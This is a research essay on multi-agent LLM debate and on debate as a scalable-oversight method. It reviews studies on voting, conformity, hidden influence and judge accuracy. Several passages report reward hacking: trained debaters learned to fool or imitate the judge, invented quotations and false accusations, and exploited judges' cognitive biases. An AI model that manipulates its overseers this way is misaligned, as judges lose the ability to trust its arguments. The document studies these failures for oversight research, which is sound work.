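Discussion may improve answers little or not at all, even when agents influence each other this much. In the debates run by Batra and colleagues, the majority answer after debate was correct more often than a vote on the agents' first answers, by 1.2 percentage points with Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 with Llama, and the gain for Llama could be due to chance. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five GPT-4o agents reached 77.35% accuracy by majority vote whether they read each other's full reasoning or reconsidered alone, although reading it used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

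However, all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 percentage points with Qwen, 7.4 with Llama and 3.6 with Gemma. The groups were not necessarily wrong more often, since a group that would have been wrong by two votes to one may now be wrong unanimously, but unanimity makes the wrong answer look better supported. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on its answer in 76% of debates with both Qwen and Llama. When the agents reconsidered alone, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

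Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as a number of effective independent voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' results, that is, how strongly they tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. The three agents count as three voters if ρ is 0, as 1.5 if it is 0.5, and as one if it is 1.

This matters because a vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives the standard formula for three independent voters who are each right with probability p. Their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 78.4% if p is 70%. If the voters always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

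On questions where three agents initially disagreed, they counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate. Agents that reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10, so copies of one model are far from independent even without a conversation. Using several judges doesn't guarantee independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges counted as about 2.2 independent voters.

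A figure close to 1 shows that the final agreement adds almost no evidence beyond a single agent's answer. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, and agents that agree are right or wrong together. A group that corrected every mistake would also count as one voter, so the rise in unanimous errors is better evidence than the low figure that debate can do harm.

### Agreement that hides different reasoning

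Agents that agree on an answer may still have different reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works. If the agents don't discuss their reasoning, this disagreement can remain even after a unanimous vote.

Wang and Yang had three agents answer about 1,000 medical questions and then debate for one round. For the agents that supported the majority answer, the researchers matched each step in one agent's reasoning with the most similar step in another's. They then measured how similar the matched steps were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same, and how often those steps contradicted each other.

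| | Similarity before | Similarity after | Contradictions before | Contradictions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with four options | 0.801 | 0.787 | 10.4% | 3.5% |
| Questions with three to ten options | 0.801 | 0.769 | 14.4% | 5.4% |

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 72B. Debate removed most of the visible contradictions without making the agents' reasoning more alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion and suggest that agents drop conflicting steps or adopt an answer without the reasoning behind it. On a combined score, the effect was negligible for the four-option questions and small for the others. The effect was much larger with Llama 3.3 70B, which they tested on 100 questions.

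The drop in contradictions may not be real. After debate, about 15% of the questions had no majority answer, so Wang and Yang had to leave them out, and these were probably the harder ones. When they assumed the worst about the missing questions, contradictions appeared to rise after debate. The combined score still fell under this assumption, but it was bound to, because the assumption gave the missing questions a very low score.

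Different reasoning is also not always a problem. Wang and Yang examined the 50 least aligned cases with a correct answer in each of two sets. Agents relied on conflicting facts in only two cases in the first set and one in the second. In 23 cases in the first set and 18 in the second, they took different but compatible routes to the answer, which can make it more trustworthy. More worryingly, in 11 and 15 cases respectively, an agent adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning.

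Wang and Yang then required each agent to make a specific claim, support it with a named medical fact, and agree with, dispute or extend another agent's claim. Similarity now rose during the debate, from about 0.84 to 0.91 in both sets. Conflicting facts also appeared in 12 and 15 of the 50 least aligned cases, up from two and one, probably because the format made them easier to see. Writing out their responses to each other apparently made the agents' reasoning easier to compare, but accuracy didn't improve. It fell slightly, though the fall could be due to chance.

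### Where the view falls short

Much of the evidence comes from small models. Batra and colleagues tested no models larger than about 10 billion parameters, and Ni and Zou's largest had 27 billion. Huang and colleagues found hidden influence in models as large as GPT-OSS-120B, so it isn't confined to the smallest models. None of these studies tested the strongest current models.

A bigger limitation is that these methods only suit certain kinds of questions. Forcing an early answer requires a list of options, and a private answer is hard to interpret unless the question has a definite answer. Agents in a forum often write comments instead of choosing between options. A vague comment about digital existence may show no influence because there was none, and these methods can't distinguish that from hidden influence. Debates don't necessarily involve hidden influence either. In Qian's opinion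 debates, agents openly answered each other, but their positions hardly moved.

The view also doesn't explain why agents fail to mention what influenced them, which may be a general tendency of language models. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time. If so, asking agents to explain themselves will help only partly, because an explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

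Unstated influence can be enough if only the final answer matters and someone can check it. Otherwise, mistakes are harder to correct because the agents haven't explained what influenced them. In the library example, A may know that the grant pays out a year late but has no reason to bring it up if C never mentions the grant.

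## Tests that separate the explanations

The five explanations imply different changes that would make agents respond to one another, and they leave open whether agents that do so reach better answers. Transcripts can't settle either question because several causes usually act in the same conversation. The useful evidence comes from experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

### What each explanation predicts

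The table shows what each explanation predicts for engagement after five changes, assuming that explanation is the only cause of parallel monologue. In the first row, a message that was missing from the agent's prompt becomes visible. The other rows start from an ordinary broadcast debate, where every agent can already read every message. The last column is mainly about agents' answers, since unstated influence doesn't show in the text. "Untested" marks a cell with no test result, and "unclear" means the closest test is inconclusive.

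| Change | Agents don't see or can't sort messages | Agents follow their instructions | Nothing rewards a reply | No agent has the turn | Influence goes unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message becomes visible | Large rise: supported | Rise only if the prompt asks for a reply: untested | Little change: contradicted | Rise only if the message addresses the agent: untested | Answers change more than text: supported |
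| The message addresses one agent | Little change: unclear | Little change: unclear | Little change: unclear | Large rise: unclear | Answers change more than text: unclear |
| The prompt requests a reply | Little change: contradicted | Large rise: supported | Some rise, often in empty replies: unclear | Little change: contradicted | Text changes more than answers: supported |
| Training rewards replies | Little change: untested | Little change: untested | Large rise: untested | Little change: untested | Text reveals more of the influence: untested |
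| Unrelated text replaces the message | Fall to the level of a hidden message: supported | Fall only if the prompt asks for a reply: untested | Little change: contradicted | Fall only if the message addressed the agent: untested | Answers stop responding to peers: supported |

The result for visibility is the clearest. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used repair cues about five times as often when it could see a challenge. But they made every agent reply and aimed every challenge at the agent's own claim, so two cells in the visibility row are empty. The entry for unstated influence comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, in which agents gave a false answer in private far more often than they endorsed it in public.

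When agents can stay silent, some models decline visible challenges more often than hidden ones, while at least one does the reverse. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, GPT-5.5 declined to respond to 6.8% of visible challenges and 2.0% of hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, declined 51.3% of visible challenges and 20.0% of hidden ones. The open model gpt-oss-20B declined 23.6% and 65.9%. The paper describes the hidden challenges as ones that other commenters couldn't see, but its prompt seems to withhold the text from the model too, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Seeing an objection may make some models reply less often but more relevantly.

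The best evidence on addressed messages comes from the advice method of Bao and colleagues, which raised rebuttal scores. But the method also added messages and didn't require agents to reply, so it doesn't cleanly test any of the five predictions.

Prompt instructions clearly affect how agents reply. In the same study, a general instruction to respond to the others produced most of that rise, and Qian's tone instructions changed agents' replies much more than their answers. Instructions can also silence agents. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, a prompt to refuse every challenge kept four models silent at least 99.9% of the time, and Claude and Llama about 94%.

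The row on training is empty because researchers have measured accuracy instead of engagement. Samanta and colleagues showed that agents can learn to make better use of their peers' answers, but didn't count replies. Wu, Song and colleagues use rewards differently in *Group Perspective Matters*, to train one controller that chooses whose responses each debater reads and another that adjusts how much the debater's output varies. The debating models themselves don't change, so better results can't show that they have learned to reply.

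When Zhang and colleagues replaced the challenge with a harmless comment, they found that unrelated text has little effect. Qian's comparison with neutral filler supports this for Qwen3.8-27B, but not for Inkling. When both agents strongly agreed, the other agent's argument affected Qwen's rating of its own statement barely more than filler did, so Qwen was evidently responding to objections and not just to any message on the topic.

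The explanations based on exposure and instructions therefore have the best support so far. They can both be true, because an agent may need to see the objection in its prompt and also be asked to address it. None of these experiments varied both exposure and instructions while leaving the agent free to stay silent.

### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that majority voting accounts for most of the improvement that people credit to debate. They support this with a simple model of how agents update their beliefs.

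In the model, an agent holds a number of points for each possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the points. After each round, it adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself:

new belief in the right answer = (points for the right answer + number of agents that gave it) ÷ (all points + number of agents heard)

Suppose agents A, B and C are working out whether the library's grant will arrive in time to pay for the boiler. Each starts with three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. All three answer, and each reads every answer.

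| Right answers heard | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |

The average belief, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still exactly 60%. Some groups become more confident in the truth and others in the mistake, and these changes cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its current value.

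In this example, debate can make a majority vote slightly less accurate. Before the debate, a majority of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time. When they answer again after one round, this falls to 64.2%, because all three have heard the same lucky or unlucky set of answers.

One of the result's two main assumptions is that the other agents' average belief matches the agent's own, as it does for identical agents that all read one another. This assumption fails for a weak agent among strong ones, which would improve on average. Choi and colleagues extend the argument to mixed groups and show that a group-wide measure of belief is still not expected to change.

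The other assumption is that every answer carries the same weight, whatever reasons come with it. A specific, correct rebuttal would violate it. If B writes, "The grant pays out a year after the work, so it can't cover this winter's bill," C gets a reason as well as another vote. If each right answer comes with an argument good enough to earn it two points instead of one, the average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 66.3%. But if the wrong answers come with the more convincing arguments and earn two points, it falls to 53.5%. Debate helps in this model only if good arguments persuade agents more than bad ones do.

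The experiments in *Debate or Vote* fit the theory fairly well. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, averaged 76.9% across seven tests when they voted without debating and 73.8% after the best form of debate. The whole difference came from an arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%.

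Choi and colleagues also tracked the agents' average accuracy from round to round and describe it as essentially flat, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. That drop suggests that the agents were doing something worse than giving each answer equal weight.

They then broke the balance on purpose. In one version, the program used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, and average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Real debates have no answer key, so they also tried rules that favoured the majority's answer. These improved on ordinary debate, but even the best averaged 76.3%, just below a plain vote.

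### Peers' reasoning against unrelated reasoning

Agents in a debate get both a second chance at the question and messages from other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these effects using teams of ten identical agents that worked for three rounds and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent received its peers' reasoning about different problems.

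The table gives the percentage of questions each team answered correctly. The maths problems contain unusually large numbers, and the multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as college physics and accounting.

| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
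| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Self-correction beat debate every time, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Surprisingly, reasoning about the wrong problem did better than reasoning about the right one in five of the six rows.

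This result doesn't mean that irrelevant text helps agents. The unrelated messages were still coherent solutions, so they may have reminded agents of useful arithmetic or the required answer format. Ministral's maths result is also suspect, because reading peers' messages made its replies longer and a 350-token limit cut some off before they reached an answer.

The agents did respond to the content of their peers' messages. On the maths problems, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen agents in a team agreed on one answer after debate, compared with 71.4% after reading unrelated reasoning. Teams lost some right answers as they came to agree. At least one Qwen agent ended with the right answer in 64.5% of debates and 70.3% of self-correction runs.

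Bertalanič and Fortuna prompted agents to evaluate their peers' reasoning carefully, but didn't measure whether the agents engaged with it. So their results are good evidence against simply showing small models each other's answers, but weaker evidence against a real exchange of objections.

### Where a changed answer comes from

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the causes of individual changes of answer. GPT-4o agents reconsidered each disputed question in three separate runs: alone, with their four peers' answers, and with both the answers and the peers' reasons.

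The researchers counted a change of answer as spontaneous if the agent also changed its answer when working alone. They attributed the change to the peers' answers if the agent kept its answer when working alone but adopted a peer's after seeing the peers' answers. They attributed it to the peers' reasons if the agent adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the full reasoning.

| Cause | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
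|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 1,687 of the 5,200 cases never changed, and 143 fit none of these categories. Spontaneous changes were the most common and the most helpful. Changes that needed the peers' reasons were the rarest, and slightly more of them were harmful than helpful.

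The categories depend on the order of the checks, since a case counted as spontaneous can't also be attributed to peers. The wording of the control matters too. On another set of questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also varies by model. On the main test, reconsidering alone changed 11.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.1% of Qwen3-Plus's.

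Compared with self-correction, seeing peers' reasoning had no net effect on the accuracy of the group's final decisions. It turned 107 wrong majority answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones. One reason is that, among agents that started wrong and kept their answer when working alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer.

Even when a peer had the right answer, agents didn't use the reasons very well. After seeing only answers, about 33% of the agents that started wrong switched to a right answer, and about 24% of those that started right switched to a wrong one. Adding reasons raised these figures to about 40% and 32%. All four figures are adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, so the reasons made agents more likely to change their answers without helping them tell good arguments from bad ones. The gap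 may exist because GPT-4o already leaned towards the right answers.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found a similar pattern when panels of seven LLM judges from different providers decided whether computer programs were correct. The judges were unanimous on 43.2% of the programs at first and on 83.6% after each judge looked again alone. Seeing one another's verdicts raised this to about 90%, and adding short excerpts of reasoning raised it to about 94%. On a similar set of programs, three rounds of debate changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

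When Shu showed the judges random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes were towards the random majority. These figures come mostly from easier cases, because Shu had to drop programs with any unreadable verdict, and the judges disagreed most about those. Even so, a second look produced most of the agreement, and the peers' reasons added little.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, and in the first round in which Shu's judges saw each other's reasoning, the peers had written their reasoning before reading anyone else's answer, so it explained their own views and couldn't point out another agent's particular mistake. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of specific rebuttal that would violate the assumption in *Debate or Vote*. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the advice came closer to a specific rebuttal and improved accuracy, while a general instruction to respond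 hardly did. Engagement may improve answers only when the objection identifies a real error.

### Varying each cause separately

One experiment could settle most of the disagreement about what makes agents engage. Give agent C a question with a known answer and let it write a solution. Another agent then objects to one particular step. Half of the objections are correct and half are plausible but wrong. C can reply or pass. The researchers vary four things independently:

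| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Visibility | C sees the objection, an unrelated message of the same length, or only a notice that someone has written |
| Addressee | The message or notice goes to everyone and all agents write next, or it names C and only C writes next |
| Instruction | "Give your view of the problem" or "Answer the last speaker's main point" |
| Reward | C's training rewarded its own right answers, or it rewarded replies that led the group to a right answer |

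This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The two versions of C should be copies of one open model, trained the same amount on the same questions, so that extra practice can't explain a difference between them.

Each run needs a score for all four steps. The program's log shows whether C was exposed to the objection. To measure influence, the researchers compare C's answers with those from matching runs that contained the unrelated message. Forcing an early answer would also suggest whether C's answer had changed before it wrote anything. To score engagement, people who don't know which setting a text came from check whether it addresses the disputed step. They must count a reasoned "no" as engagement, as well as a concession.

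To test for revision, the researchers compare C's public answers before and after the objection. The prompt should also ask for a private answer, as in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), where agents write one answer for the group and another that no other agent sees. If C changes only its private answer, the objection may still have influenced it.

The explanations would then predict different results. If C deals with the disputed step whenever it can see the objection, whatever the instruction and addressee, the problem is mostly delivery. If C ignores a visible objection until the prompt asks for a response, instructions matter more. If naming C and giving it the turn has a large effect even with the weaker instruction, that would support the turn-taking explanation. If objections influence C without its saying so, its private answers will change after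 a visible objection while its text still ignores the objection. The causes may also combine. For example, the reward may matter only when C has the turn.

For the comparison to be valid, the researchers would have to keep the same version of each model throughout, because in *Toward Agentic Governance*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 percentage points in how often they declined to respond. They would also need many different questions, since repeated runs of one question are not independent evidence.

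Using both correct and incorrect objections would also help test whether more engagement improves accuracy. If C engages more but gives in to both kinds equally often, the added engagement won't produce better answers. The result would apply mainly to tasks with a checkable answer. To explain Moltbook, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in a forum where agents choose which threads to open and have nothing to decide together.

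## What this means for debate as a method of oversight

Even some parallel monologue undermines debate as a method of oversight, because debaters have to respond to each other's arguments for it to work. Researchers designed debate for questions that a judge could not settle alone, so the judge needs one debater to show where the other went wrong. Voting among agents still works with some parallel monologue, since it produces an answer whether or not the agents respond to each other.

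*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models whose work people can't check unaided. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins. Over many games, the models should learn to give answers they can defend, and people could then use those answers without holding a debate each time.

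The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say experiments have to show whether this is true in any particular setting.

### How an opponent helps the judge

Suppose a debater called Alice argues in four steps that the library can afford both of its projects:

1. The boiler costs $40,000.
2. A grant will pay half of that.
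3. The grant will arrive before the boiler bill is due.
4. Evening opening costs $30,000, so the total of $50,000 fits the budget.

Step 3 of Alice's argument is false, and the judge has time to check only one of the four steps. If her opponent, Bob, says, "The grant pays out a year after the work," the judge checks step 3 and finds the mistake. A judge who picks a step at random finds it one time in four.

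Now suppose Bob ignores Alice's argument and gives a separate four-step case for postponing evening opening. The judge now has two unexamined speeches with eight steps in total, so checking one step at random finds Alice's mistake one time in eight. A careful judge might notice that the speeches conflict on the grant, but only if Bob happens to mention the grant.

A good reply helps even more when the argument is long. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob names the half whose count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

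| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The judge only has to add up the counts and see that 15 is 3 × 5. Twenty rounds would be enough for a range of about a million numbers. But if Bob spoke generally about primes instead of naming a half, the judge would still have to check the whole range.

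Irving and colleagues prove that when the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. This very large class contains the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, in theory, the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript.

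Most experiments use a looser format. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a version in which the judge evaluates the whole transcript and doesn't have to focus on one decisive point. This makes the debate less brittle, but the format doesn't force the debaters to narrow their disagreement.

### What carries over from multi-agent debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judged debate from multi-agent debate, where agents seek a joint answer and have no assigned opponent. Some problems of multi-agent debate therefore don't arise in judged debate.

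Premature consensus is much less likely when two debaters must defend opposite answers. A debater that never revises its position isn't at fault either, because only the judge is supposed to change position. In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

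*Debate or Vote* argues that discussion leaves average belief unchanged. This doesn't apply directly to oversight by debate, because a judge who hears one debater on each side has no majority to count. But the judge, too, benefits only if good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones.

Debaters can also fail to see or respond to each other's arguments. They can still write at the same time, before either has read the other's message, and a debater with a side to defend may just repeat its own case unless it is prompted to reply. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share a mistake, and then neither will point it out.

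### Debate against a single advocate

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. The researchers choose the answer, and it is wrong half the time.

In early experiments with human debaters, debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debates between LLMs were more successful in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine.

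Two later studies tested people on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

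The table shows the judges' accuracy without help and then with it.

| Judges | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs, Khan and colleagues | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| People, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better every time, but the result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The judges in the debate condition started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only modestly above 50%.

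LLM judges gained less consistently in that study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more LLM judges didn't significantly help, whereas a weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single advocate on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

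A single advocate is also an easy baseline to beat. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge in the 2024 experiments believed the lone advocate about 90% of the time. If a judge is equally likely to believe the advocate whether the advocate is right or wrong, and the advocate is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

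Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the advocate defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed such an advocate about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

### Whether the rebuttal itself helps

In a debate, the judge hears a case for each answer and sees each case challenged. Comparing debate with a single advocate can't separate these two benefits.

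A fairer control is double consultancy, in which the judge hears an advocate for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's arguments. This is close to a deliberate parallel monologue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used this control, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it was the strongest of the study's baselines. Some of debate's advantage over a single advocate may therefore come from hearing both sides.

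When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, judges' accuracy didn't change significantly. The debaters normally wrote at the same time, so in a one-round debate neither could read the other's speech before writing their own. Letting the second debater see the first one's latest argument before replying made no significant difference either. Khan and colleagues let human judges ask the debaters questions between rounds, and this didn't make the judges more accurate.

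These results fit poorly with the theory, which predicts that a judge will do better once the debaters start exposing each other's mistakes. But the debaters had no training in using the extra rounds. They also knew which answer their opponent had to defend, so they could anticipate some of the opponent's arguments even in their first speech.

Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttal with newer models, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic read it and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

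The table compares debate to using a single advocate. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the answer for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, single advocate | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
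| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Such a judge may not benefit from a correct rebuttal. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

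When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds, scores in the three successful pairs didn't measurably change, and the judges' verdicts matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time. The critic's opening still responded to the proposed answer, so this result doesn't show that engagement is useless. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent advocate did not close the gap. One specific objection seems to help a good deal, but arguing about it further adds little.

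Further argument may matter more when the judge is very weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the solution was right. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism gave no advantage with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, criticism helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more, making Alice's solutions almost as accurate as they had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

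These studies vary the number of speeches or what the debaters can read, but not whether a speech addresses the step in dispute, so they don't isolate the effect of engagement. A direct test would keep the number and length of speeches the same and compare second speeches that must answer a particular step with ones that only add to the speaker's own case.

### Rewards for winning

If agents fail to reply because nothing rewards them for it, training them to win debates should help. In the setup that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used, the judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to one debater, Alice, she earns 0.75 and her opponent, Bob, earns 0.25. Bob can therefore earn more by finding something in Alice's solution that the judge will reject.

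The reward did change how Bob behaved. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. Later, Bob rarely did, even when instructed in the prompt to confirm correct solutions. The reward had overridden the prompt, which is evidence against the view that agents mainly follow their instructions.

Training with a critic also improved Alice's solutions. Their accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when Alice trained with the judge alone and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Without Bob, accuracy declined after its peak because Alice learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of Alice's responses contained text that imitated the judge or Bob.

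*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found a similar benefit, with judges' accuracy rising by four percentage points after debaters trained to win. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* is less encouraging. The researchers didn't train the debaters, but selected their most successful arguments as a stand-in for training. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic to win added little.

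Rewarding debaters for winning rewards them for persuading the judge, which they can also do with false objections. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, the replies contained bold text, capital letters and accusations. In early tests without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, even with the ordinary judge, so the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words. Such a limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

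Human judges can be manipulated too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had people judge debates in which one side exploited a cognitive bias. In 121 of 194 responses (62%), the judge chose that side. Judges who had noticed a bias chose it about as often as the rest. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments chose it in only two of eight cases. This fits the idea that pointing out a contradiction protects the judge, but eight cases are very few.

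Persuasion doesn't have to favour the wrong side, though. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a model preferred. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates and lowered it when the judge heard only one advocate. When both debaters improved, the one with the right answer gained more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a weaker effect across their wider range of questions. The advantage may also depend on evidence the judge can trust, which Khan and colleagues provided by marking genuine quotations.

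Debaters could also engage without competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step, and a judge checks the result. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with the two stronger judges. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed solution than to choose between two skilled opponents.

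### A protocol that prescribes what to answer

Sometimes a debater knows that an argument contains a false step but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of the ranges must contain a factor, but finding it could take an impossibly long time. Even if Bob wants to engage with Alice's argument, Bob can't give the judge a specific rebuttal.

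Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by changing what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
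4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is:

reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if Alice said "too high" and 0 if Alice said "about right". The truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Bob's reward is Alice's reward with the opposite sign.

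Suppose Alice's library argument has one false step and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each of the four steps a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step at random and says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. Bob can therefore stop her from gaining from a hidden mistake without finding it. But if all four steps are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.25 every time.

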